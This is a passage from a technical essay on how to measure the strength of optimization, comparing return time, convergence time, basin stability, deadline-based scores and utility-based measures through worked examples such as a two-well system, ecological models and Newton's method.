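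For strength of optimization in Flint's sense, the random test seems the better default, because it counts every perturbation the system recovers from and matches his ranking of the ball with and without the robot. It should cover a range of perturbation sizes, since a single size can make almost any system seem to recover always or never. If the system has opponents, the worst case they could cause with their actual knowledge and resources is more relevant. Finding it takes a search, because no practical number of random perturbations will come close to it.

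## Speed of convergence

The return probability and the minimal critical shock depend only on whether a system eventually returns to its attractor, however long that takes. Other measures take the return time into account. Some use only the system's behaviour very close to the attractor, so they describe only small disturbances, while others use trajectories from all over the basin.

### Small disturbances

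The characteristic return time is the time a small displacement takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its size. In the two-well system, substituting x = 1 + y into the rate x − x³ gives y' = −2y − 3y² − y³, where y is the displacement from the attractor at x = 1. When y is small, the last two terms are negligible, so y' ≈ −2y. The displacement then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), and the return time is 0.5. In a system with several variables, displacements may shrink faster in some directions than in others, and the slowest direction determines the return time.

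With several variables, a displacement can also grow before it shrinks. Reactivity is the fastest rate at which any small displacement initially grows, as a fraction of its size. Maximal amplification is the largest factor by which one ever grows. Krakovská and colleagues compare three linear systems that all settle at zero:

| System | Return time | Reactivity | Maximal amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
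| A: y₁' = −2y₁, y₂' = 5y₁ − y₂ | 1 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| B: y₁' = −2y₁ + y₂, y₂' = 12.17y₁ − 13.17y₂ | 1 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| C: y₁' = −2y₁, y₂' = y₁ − y₂ | 1 | −0.79 | 1 |

The three systems have the same return time, although a displacement can grow by 38% in A, by 7% in B and not at all in C. But A and C are the same system in different units, since measuring y₂ in units five times as large turns the equations of A into those of C. Whether a displacement grows at first can therefore depend on the units of each variable, but the return time doesn't.

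### Large disturbances

Morr and colleagues define the convergence time of a starting state as the time its trajectory takes to come within a distance ε of the attractor. For the two-well system, a formula gives the time from a to b, if both are between 0 and 1:

time = ln(b/√(1 − b²)) − ln(a/√(1 − a²))

The table uses ε = 0.01. Its third column shows the prediction from the return time alone, assuming the displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) all the way.

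| Start | Convergence time | Prediction from the return time | Convergence pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

The prediction is good at 0.9 but nearly four times too low at 0.001. Close to the ridge at 0, x³ is negligible and the rate is almost exactly x, so a state takes 2.3 time units to move ten times as far from the ridge. Starting ten times closer to the ridge therefore adds 2.3 to the convergence time, which has no upper bound.

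This makes the maximum useless as a summary of the basin. The slowest of 100,000 random starts typically takes about 13 time units and the slowest of a million about 15, so the maximum mostly reflects the sample size. Morr and colleagues use the median, which is 1.77 for the two-well system. The mean, 2.1, would also work here because very slow starts are rare, but a few outliers can shift the mean more than they shift the median.

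Morr and colleagues also introduce convergence pace, which is the convergence time divided by the starting distance from the attractor. Like minutes per kilometre, it is higher when the return is slower. They intend it to make large and small disturbances comparable, but by this measure the start at 0.9 is slower than the one at 0.001. Near an attractor, each halving of the distance takes the same time, so the convergence time grows with the logarithm of the distance. Dividing the convergence time by ln(distance/ε) instead seems fairer. This gives 0.53 for the start at 0.9, close to the return time, and 1.9 for the start at 0.001, where the ridge does slow the system down.

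### Deadlines

If a late return is as bad as none, we can count only the starts that arrive by a deadline. The finite-time basin is the set of these starts, and its probability is the finite-time basin stability. For the two-well system, with the state drawn uniformly from the whole interval, a deadline has these effects:

| Deadline | Starts that arrive in time | Finite-time basin stability | Basin-to-target score |
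|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 4% | 2.90 bits |
| 2 | 0.69 to 2 | 33% | 6.03 bits |
| 3 | 0.33 to 2 | 42% | 6.38 bits |
| 5 | 0.05 to 2 | 49% | 6.61 bits |
| None | everything above 0 | 50% | 6.64 bits |

A deadline for convergence can matter even when every starting state eventually reaches the target. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) applies one to a model of the carbon in the atmosphere, the land and the sea. If people take carbon from the land slowly enough, every starting state leads to a world with vegetation, so basin stability is 1. However, some trajectories first linger very close to a global desert, which would be catastrophic for life, and the deadline excludes these trajectories.

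The method of van Kan and colleagues also allows other conditions, such as a region that the trajectory must never enter. That might suit the carbon model better, since even a brief passage through a desert state could be fatal.

*How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2018) combines speed and basin size without a deadline. Lundström's expected rate of return is the average of 1/(T + 1) over all tested starting points, where T is the convergence time, and points that never return count as zero. The two-well system scores 0.18. The 1 in the formula keeps very small disturbances from dominating the average, but it is also an amount of time, so it affects comparisons between fast and slow systems. If the system ran ten times as fast, its score would rise only to 0.42. Lundström suggests a smaller constant for very fast systems, and with 0.1 the faster system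 would score 1.8.

### Bits per unit of time

The score in the deadline table is 2.90 bits after one time unit, close to the rate at which a small range of states around the attractor narrows. The width of that range shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), which is 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 bits per time unit.

Elsewhere in the basin, the width of a short interval changes at a relative rate of 1 − 3x², the derivative of x − x³. At x = 2, the width shrinks at a rate of 15.9 bits per unit of time. It stays constant at x = 0.577 and grows at 1.4 bits per unit of time beside the ridge at x = 0.

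With several variables, the rate of narrowing is the sum of the rates in all directions, but the return time depends only on the slowest one. For example, twenty copies of the two-well system together lose 58 bits per unit of time near their attractor, but they don't settle any sooner than one copy.

The Duffing oscillator shows that a high rate of narrowing doesn't imply an early arrival. With friction 0.2, the mass swings back and forth around 1 with a return time of 10, and the system loses 0.29 bits per unit of time. With friction 20, it loses 29 bits per unit of time, but the return time is still 9.95. Heavy friction removes the velocity almost at once, and the position then moves slowly towards 1, so nearly all of the extra bits describe the velocity.

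### Gradient descent and Newton's method

We can measure an algorithm's speed of convergence in bits of precision gained per step. Flint's program for computing √2 uses gradient descent on (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.01, each step near √2 multiplies the error by 1 − 16 × 0.01 = 0.84, which gains log₂(1/0.84), or about 0.25 bits. Starting from 1, the program needs about 200 steps to reach machine precision, roughly the limit for a 64-bit number.

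The estimate stalls about three representable numbers below √2, because the next correction is too small to change it. A run that approaches from above stalls above √2. Overwriting the estimate can therefore change the last digits of the answer, although Flint expected the final output to be identical bit for bit.

Newton's method solves x² = 2 by repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it goes to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, and reaches machine precision at the fifth step. The first four steps add 2.3, 5.1, 10.2 and 20.3 bits of accuracy. The gain roughly doubles each time because the new error is proportional to the square of the old one, so no single number of bits per step describes the method.

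Much of the gap between 200 steps and five comes from the step size. With a step size of 0.0625, the factor 1 − 16 × 0.0625 is zero, and gradient descent takes six steps.

With more variables, one step size may not suit them all. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which the slope is 0.2x₁ in one direction and 4x₂ in the other. The error in x₂ shrinks only if the step size is below 0.5. At any such step size, x₁ loses less than 10% of its error per step, which is under 0.16 bits. Newton's method would find this minimum in one step, but each of its steps takes more computation. For n variables, it normally needs about n² second derivatives and the solution of n equations, while gradient descent needs only n slopes. Counting steps is fair for √2, where a step takes about the same amount of computation in either method, but it would overstate the speed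 of Newton's method on a problem with a million variables.

### Whether speed belongs in the measure

Multiplying every velocity by the same constant changes how fast the system moves but not the path it takes. Changing x' = x − x³ to x' = 10(x − x³) reduces the return time from 0.5 to 0.05 and the median convergence time from 1.77 to 0.18, and raises the rate of narrowing to 29 bits per unit of time. The basin, the target set and the minimal critical shock don't change, so speed is separate information, and whether to include it in a measure of optimization is a choice.

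Rohin Shah suggested scoring an object partly by how quickly the system reaches its target. Flint lists robustness, duality and retargetability, but not speed. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* mentions strength, robustness and target as things to calculate, but also omits speed. One reason to leave speed out is that few people would call a ball a stronger optimizer than a tree, even though the ball reaches the bottom of a valley in seconds and the tree needs decades to reach full size.

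Speed affects what a system can survive. The two-well system withstands repeated leftward kicks of 0.5 only if they come more than about 1.44 time units apart, while a version that runs ten times as fast can withstand them every 0.15 time units. Survival depends on the recovery time relative to the time between disturbances, so slow recovery need not harm a system that is rarely disturbed. This ratio is the same whether we measure time in seconds or years. A deadline likewise provides a time against which to compare the system's speed. It therefore seems better to account for speed through the disturbances or deadlines a system faces than to add a separate term for it.

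For algorithms, the natural alternative to measuring time is measuring the resources used. Yudkowsky had proposed dividing bits of optimization by resources, but the economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky agreed that the method was "very naive". He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But random guessing needs about 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, tries to achieve 40 bits. If each guess takes one operation, the 40-bit mind is barely better than guessing, while guessing would take about 600 billion times as many operations as the 80-bit mind to achieve 80 bits.

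### Scoring a search against a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, build a measure on this kind of comparison. They want to measure intelligence in organisms with and without brains, and they define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(expected cost of a random walk / expected cost for the agent)

A K of 0 means the search does no better than chance, and each additional unit means a tenfold increase in efficiency. Yudkowsky's two minds would score 0.04 and 11.8 by this formula. Chis-Ciure and Levin intend the resources used to be measured in physical units such as joules, though both of their worked examples use time.

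Their first example is an amoeba that crawls 100 micrometres up a chemical gradient to a patch of food. They estimate that this takes about 100 seconds. They estimate the time for a random walk by dividing the square of the distance by a measured rate of random movement. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so K is about 2.2.

This formula roughly describes how long a random walker takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction. Finding a particular patch takes much longer, and on an unlimited surface the average time is infinite. In a round dish with a radius of 1 millimetre, a random walker needs about 23 days on average to find a patch with a radius of 10 micrometres, which gives a K of 4.3. In a dish ten times as wide, K is 6.3. The agent's time is also doubtful, because 100 micrometres in 100 seconds is several times faster than these amoebae usually crawl.

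Their second example is a flatworm that loses its head in a barium solution and grows a new one that tolerates barium. The tolerant heads differ from normal ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these genes. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new one every 30 hours, they would need 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm took 37 days, so K is about 21.

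The figure of ten genes is a guess, and K depends heavily on it. Five genes would give a K of 8.6, and twenty would give 44. The calculation also uses the time to try every combination once, although a search can stop at the first one that works. If only one combination works, stopping there lowers K by 0.3 on average, but if one in a million works, it lowers K by about 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative, but that seems hard to judge without knowing how many combinations work.

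They also say that K adds up over independent stages of a search. This holds only if the stages' ratios multiply, which they usually don't when one stage follows another. If each of two stages takes random search 1,000 steps and the agent 10, the whole search takes 2,000 steps against 20. K is then 2, the same as for either stage alone, rather than the 4 that adding would give.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", and they require the random walk to have the same moves and costs as the agent. This comparison is uninformative for a simple attractor such as the two-well system, which has only one possible move in each state. A random walk with the same moves would follow the same path as the system. We would have to invent other moves for the walker, and we could then get any K by changing its speed.

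K is much more useful for comparing two methods on the same problem. Guessing √2 at random from the 64-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ tries. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes 200 steps, which gives a K of 13.4, and Newton's method takes 5, which gives 15.0. The difference of 1.6 is the base-10 logarithm of 200/5, so it doesn't depend on the baseline.

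### One-shot solvers and finite horizons

The program that finds a minimum by solving an equation once doesn't produce a sequence of improving guesses, so we can't measure its speed in bits per step. It still has a running time, and if the state includes the computer's memory, its convergence time is the time until the answer appears there. We can therefore compare it with gradient descent by the total computing time each needs to reach a given accuracy, but not by behaviour near the target. If somebody overwrites the answer after the program has finished, nothing corrects it, so the return time is infinite.

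If the one-shot solver ran in a loop, it would replace any wrong answer on the next pass, as long as the problem and the code in its memory were intact. Newton's method on a quadratic function works this way, since it jumps to the minimum from any point. The one-shot solver's weakness is therefore that it stops, not that it doesn't improve its answer gradually.

Flint points out that every sealed system eventually runs down. Every trajectory in the building crew's chamber therefore ends in a uniform gas, so the finished house has no basin by the usual definition. Flint's option of considering only behaviour up to a time T avoids this problem but requires choosing T.

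The horizon T is easy to choose if the system settles into a valley much faster than noise dislodges it. With noise of strength 0.3, the two-well system typically reaches the bottom of a valley within a few time units and stays in that valley for about 1,150 on average. If it starts well inside the right-hand valley, it will almost certainly still be there at T = 10 and has about a 92% chance of being there at T = 100, so any horizon from about 10 to 100 gives nearly the same basin. By T = 10,000 it is about equally likely to be in either valley, wherever it started. If the noise were strong enough to dislodge the system about as fast as it settles, no horizon would give a clear basin.

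A one-day horizon is too short for the building crew to finish a house, and after a thousand years only ruins may remain.

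## Comparing systems when the measures disagree

A system can be fast but have a small basin, or have a large basin but not tolerate large shocks. But these measures sometimes agree. Lundström applied five measures of resilience to a model of a harvested population, and all five rose with the harvesting rate up to about 0.8 and then fell. He thinks they agreed because the model is nearly linear over a large region around its equilibrium.

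Three identical balls, each at rest on its own stand, illustrate how the measures can disagree. The stands have the same shape close to the ball, so measures based on tiny displacements give the same result for all three. The third stand is wider than the second, but its ball rests near the edge. The third ball therefore has a larger basin than the second, but a smaller push can knock it off.

### Three models near a sudden change

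Morr and colleagues used their two-stage algorithm on three models while changing one parameter of each in small steps.

The first model represents the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north, using the salt content of three large boxes of ocean. It has two attractors, one with today's strong circulation and one with a weak or reversed circulation. Melting ice adds fresh water to the North Atlantic, and the strong state disappears when the parameter for this flow reaches about 0.39. As the parameter approaches that value, the strong state's basin stability falls steadily to zero, and its return time after tiny displacements grows without limit. The median convergence time also rises at first, but it drops steeply just before the strong state disappears, so judging by this measure alone would give the false impression that the circulation was becoming safer.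 Morr and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the shrinking basin has by then lost the starting points that took longest to return.

The second model describes prey (x) and predators (y):

x' = x(1 − x)(x − E) − sy and y' = y(0.4s − 1), where s = x²/(2.05x² − 2.6x + 1)

In a predator-prey model, Morr and colleagues raised E, the level below which the prey die out even without predators, from 0.35 to 0.45. The two species coexist at constant numbers until E reaches about 0.398, and then in a repeating cycle. At about 0.423 the cycle touches the edge of its basin and vanishes, and at least one species dies out whatever the starting numbers. The median convergence time rises until the cycle appears and then falls abruptly. Basin stability is still well above zero just before the collapse and then drops straight to zero, so Morr and colleagues call it an unreliable warning in this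 model.

The minimal critical shock must fall to zero when the cycle touches the edge, but the summary lists it as flat before then. It was probably too small throughout for a fall to be noticeable, since losing nearly all the predators is enough to prevent recovery and the sampled predator numbers only ranged from 0 to 0.05.

In one of Lundström's models, a distance does give a good warning. A spring holds a wagon away from a magnet, and the wagon's safe position disappears when the spring's stiffness falls to about 0.054. The basin stays large until just before that point, but the least energy needed to push the wagon into the magnet falls almost in a straight line as the spring weakens.

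The third system Morr and colleagues study, Lorenz-84, is a very simple model of westerly winds and the waves that travel through them. It can have three attractors at once: a steady state, a cycle and a chaotic attractor, on which the motion never repeats. As a parameter for the forcing of the waves rises to about 1.63, the chaotic attractor's basin stability increases before the attractor merges with the cycle and disappears. If the parameter falls towards 1.63, the cycle's median convergence time rises before chaos appears, while its basin stability hardly changes. Requiring convergence within 20 time units excludes large parts of the basins of the cycle and the steady state, but almost none of the chaotic attractor's basin.

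Morr and colleagues found no general law for how the measures behave near such changes.

### Five species and four winners

The disagreement doesn't require complicated models. Krakovská and colleagues compare five imaginary species whose populations all follow

x' = rx(1 − x)(x/L − 1)

where x is the population as a share of what the environment can support, r is the growth rate, and L is the threshold below which the species dies out. Four of their indicators have simple formulas here, which give these values for the healthy population at x = 1:

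| Species | r | L | Distance to threshold | Rate of return after tiny displacements | Height of the ridge | Strongest steady loss it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.128 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 3.03 | 0.161 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 3.75 | 0.158 | 0.410 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 3.33 | 0.071 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 4.29 | 0.055 | 0.275 |

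Each indicator ranks a different system first, and the first two rank the systems in nearly opposite order. Krakovská and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the indicators measure different things. The distance to the threshold is the relevant indicator for someone worried about a single catastrophe, and the steady loss is the relevant one for someone planning a fishery.

### Four versions of the two-well system

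The two-well system and three of its variants show the same thing for the quantities in earlier sections. The kicks in the table start from the attractor, have a typical length of 1 and do not change any dummy variables. The same rule holds beyond x = 2.

| System | Basin-to-target score | Basin stability | Minimal critical shock | Returns after random kicks | Median convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
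| Two-well system | 6.64 bits | 50% | 1 | 84% | 1.77 |
| Twenty copies that must all reach 1 | 133 bits | one in a million | 1 | 99.99% | 4.6 |
| The same system, ten times faster | 6.64 bits | 50% | 1 | 84% | 0.18 |
| The same system with 1,000 dummies | 1,006.64 bits | 50% | 1 | 84% | 1.77 |

No two columns give the same ranking. The dummies do best on the first measure, the twenty copies come last on the second, and all four systems tie on the third. The copies do best on the fourth, and the fast version does best on the fifth.

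The system of twenty copies has the lowest basin stability but withstands random kicks best, because a kick of length 1 from the attractor moves each copy by only about 0.22. It also converges slowly, because it reaches the target only when the slowest copy has converged.

### Combining the numbers

Mitra, Kurths and Donner (2015), in *An integrative quantifier of multistability in complex systems based on ecological resilience*, multiply several quantities together. Their integral stability of an attractor is

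PR / (the sum of PR over all attractors)

P is the minimal critical shock. R is the resistance added up over the whole basin. The resistance at a point is the rate at which neighbouring trajectories converge there, measured in the direction of slowest convergence. R also depends on basin size, because a bigger basin has more points to add up.

They test the measure on the rainforest model from Menck and colleagues, in which the forest settles at a tree cover of 0.8 and dies if the cover falls below a threshold. With their settings, the formula gives:

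| Threshold | Basin stability | Minimal critical shock | Integral stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.79 | 21% | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The forest state disappears at a threshold of 0.8. Basin stability drops from 20% to zero with little warning, while integral stability declines smoothly. Mitra and colleagues consider this one of the main advantages of integral stability, and they find the same contrast in a model of a planet covered in daisies. But in the forest model the warning comes from the minimal critical shock, which would have given the same warning on its own.

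Because integral stability is divided by the total over all attractors, an attractor's value also depends on the others. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the remaining trees below it die ten times more slowly. The forest's integral stability rises from 0.15 to 0.64 because the savanna has become weaker, although nothing changes inside the forest's basin. A system with only one attractor always scores 1. In all four systems in the previous table, integral stability equals basin stability because the attractors are mirror images of each other. Running a system ten times faster doesn't change its integral stability, because every resistance is multiplied by ten and the factor cancels.

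The formula has a worse problem in one dimension. The resistance at x is minus the slope of the rate, so adding it up over the basin gives the rate at the left end minus the rate at the right end. The rate is zero on a ridge, so any basin between two ridges has a total resistance of zero if the rate changes smoothly. The system x' = −sin x, on the interval from −3π to 3π, has three such basins, and the formula divides zero by zero. The problem is absent from the forest model only because its rate jumps at the threshold.

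A weighted sum is the more familiar way to combine numbers. Suppose we rescale the distance to the threshold and the rate of return so that the worst of the five species gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then take a weighted average. The winner depends on the weight given to distance:

- below 28%, species 5
- from 28% to 61%, species 3
- from 61% to 69%, species 2
- above 69%, species 1

The rescaling also makes the result depend on which systems are in the comparison. With equal weights, species 3 ranks above species 1. If we add a sixth species with a threshold of 0.7 and a rate of return of 20, the rescaled differences in rate among the first five shrink to almost nothing, and species 1 ranks above species 3. Multiplying the two measures avoids this problem, since a change of units multiplies every product by the same factor, but multiplying assumes that doubling the distance counts as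 much as doubling the rate.

### Counting only clear wins

A partial order compares systems without assigning weights to the measures. One system counts as stronger than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, the two are not comparable. This method assumes only that people agree on the list of measures and which direction is better for each.

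However, this partial order ranks only one of the ten pairs among the five species, placing species 3 above species 4 because it does better on all four indicators. Even that ranking disappears if we add a fifth indicator from Krakovská and colleagues, which is how far the population falls if the environment supports 10% less for ten time units. Both species fall almost exactly to 0.9, but species 4 ends up higher by about a trillionth. A partial order treats this difference like any other, so in practice it needs a margin below which differences count as ties.

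The partial order ranks two of the six pairs among the four versions of the two-well system. It places the fast version above the original, which seems right. It also places the version with dummies above the original, even though x behaves identically in both, because a partial order can't correct a measure that responds to something irrelevant.

Lundström doubts that any one measure is best for all applications. He accepts that measures could be combined but expects the results to be harder to interpret, so he recommends reporting several simple measures together. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair is similarly unsure that robustness has a single intuitive measure. For a pattern in the Game of Life that keeps producing gliders, he suggests flipping each cell in turn, running 1,000 steps and plotting how many gliders each flip eliminates. He expects most flips to eliminate either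 none or nearly all of them, which an average would hide.

### Six conditions on a utility-based measure

Instead of combining measures, one can write down what a good measure must satisfy and see what is left. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried this in 2023 for measures that use a utility function. Their measure takes three inputs: the probabilities of the outcomes by default, their probabilities if someone takes a certain action, and the utility of each outcome. They wanted it to meet six conditions:

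- Small changes to the inputs never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it either.
- The score is zero if the action leaves average utility unchanged.
- An action with higher average utility gets a higher score.
- If a coin toss, fair or biased, decides between two actions, the score is the corresponding average of their scores.

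They proved that only one kind of measure meets all six:

score = (average utility with the action − average utility by default) / scale

The scale is a positive number that may depend on the default probabilities and the utilities, but not on the action. (Constant utility functions have to be left out. If we shrink all utilities towards zero, the score stays the same by the second condition, but it would have to jump to zero once they are all equal.)

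The proof has three steps:

1. By the last condition, the score of an action is an average of scores for single outcomes. Each outcome x therefore has its own number v(x).
2. By the fifth condition, v ranks all gambles over outcomes in the same order as the utility function u. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two functions can do this only if one is a stretched and shifted version of the other, so v = au + b for some positive a.
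3. By the fourth condition, v averages zero under the default probabilities, which determines b. Only a remains free, and the scale is 1/a.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for something like Shannon's measure of information, which revealed things about probabilities that were hard to see directly. A rescaled gain in expected utility is much less interesting. They concede that a clever choice of scale might still produce something useful, so they treat the result as moderately strong evidence against the project, not proof that it must fail.

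Simple choices of scale have problems. Suppose outcomes are worth 0, 50 and 100, and an action raises the average from 50 to 80. If the scale is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the action scores 0.3. Adding a fourth outcome worth −900 lowers the score to 0.03, even if that outcome never happens. Altair suggested a formula in 2012 that amounts to dividing the gain by the size of the default average, but this breaks the third condition. Raising the average from 100 to 110 would score 0.1, and subtracting 90 from every utility would raise the score for the same improvement to 1.

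### Which condition to give up

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's outcomes, meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits, although its average utility is 2 rather than 3. Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits, which is also more than guaranteeing the middle outcome. If the worst outcome improves until it is as good as the middle one, the score for guaranteeing the middle outcome suddenly drops from 0.58 bits to 0.

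These failures matter only to someone who thinks the size of a utility difference should count. Altair doesn't, because he thinks optimization requires only a ranking and that utilities belong to agents, who have to choose between gambles.

One reader questioned the fourth and fifth conditions for a different reason. Someone who wants a high income could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under these conditions, even though the robbery may be harder. This objection is good if the measure is supposed to reflect difficulty, but weaker if the measure should give credit only for useful results.

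Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the sixth condition. His measure starts from disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities away from the default, whether or not the change is useful. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve an average utility at least as high. (If average utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.)

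For example, suppose there are two equally good outcomes, each with a default probability of 25%, and a bad one with 50%. An action changes these to 70%, 5% and 25%. The disturbance is 0.71 bits, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Raising both good outcomes to 37.5% would have been just as good and taken only 0.21 bits. The action therefore scores 0.21, because the rest of the disturbance didn't make a good outcome more likely.

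The measure meets the first five conditions, but its scores depend on which distribution comes first in the relative entropy. In the order that Garrabrant's formula uses, an action that guarantees the single best outcome scores infinitely many bits unless that outcome was already certain. In the opposite order, the robot that tidies a room against odds of 1 in 2,048 scores 11 bits if it never fails, the same score as under Yudkowsky's measure.

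### What carries over to basins

The 2023 result doesn't apply directly to measures based on basins, since they have no utility function. But we can treat a target set as a utility function that is 1 inside the target and 0 outside. The average utility is then the probability of being in the target. If we take the starting distribution as the default and the final distribution as the result of the action, the six conditions require

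score = (probability of ending in the target − probability of starting there) / scale

For the two-well system with uniform starts, the difference is 50% − 0.5% = 49.5%. Apart from the scale, this is basin stability with a small correction, so the conditions favour basin stability over the basin-to-target ratio.

We can account for the target's size through the choice of scale. Multiplying the difference by the number of bits from the whole space to the target gives 0.495 × 7.64 = 3.78 bits. This is the average of Altair's relative optimization from section 2, which seemed a fairly good score for a disposition. It meets all six conditions when the target is fixed and has some chance of occurring by default. The result is less discouraging for target sets than for utility functions in general, because the rarity of the target provides a natural scale.

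A measure computed only from the distributions before and after cannot depend on how long the system took or how large a shock it would have survived. The two-well system and its faster version share both distributions, so any such measure gives them the same value.

### Proposals since 2023

Later work on goals mostly does not look for a universal unit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. When the goal is unknown, the measure can also be applied to a class of candidate functions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure is objective, because each reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

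Two papers treat the strength of optimization as a parameter. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an optimizer with power k. At k = 0 it leaves the initial distribution over states unchanged, and as k grows, average value never falls and approaches the maximum. These conditions order the settings of one optimizer but don't fix a unit for k, since k² would satisfy them equally well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a parameter for "optimization pressure" limits how far an agent's policy may move from the best policies available without information about the goal. This resembles Garrabrant's disturbance, but the paper uses it to limit the agent, not to score it.

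Basins have also become easier to measure in some artificial systems. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) studies programs that learned by trial and error to reach a given square on a grid. For each program and goal, it records the next state from every state and follows the steps until they repeat. Every state belongs to the basin of the goal, of a wrong square where the program gets stuck, or of an endless loop. This gives the exact basin and the number of steps from each state, but only because the grid has few enough states to list.

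Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) tested four moving patterns in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life with continuous values, in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*. They hid small patches of the grid, so that nearby cells had to update without that information. When they hid a 3-by-3 patch at each point of a pattern's body, no position killed the pattern they call K6s, though some made it grow without limit or change into something else. Some positions killed another pattern, O2u, but in ten environments with larger hidden regions, O2u survived longest on average because it turned away from those regions more effectively.

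Large turns occurred only during long recoveries in which the pattern became badly distorted. Those recoveries would count as the worst if judged only by convergence time, even though the turns helped O2u avoid further damage.
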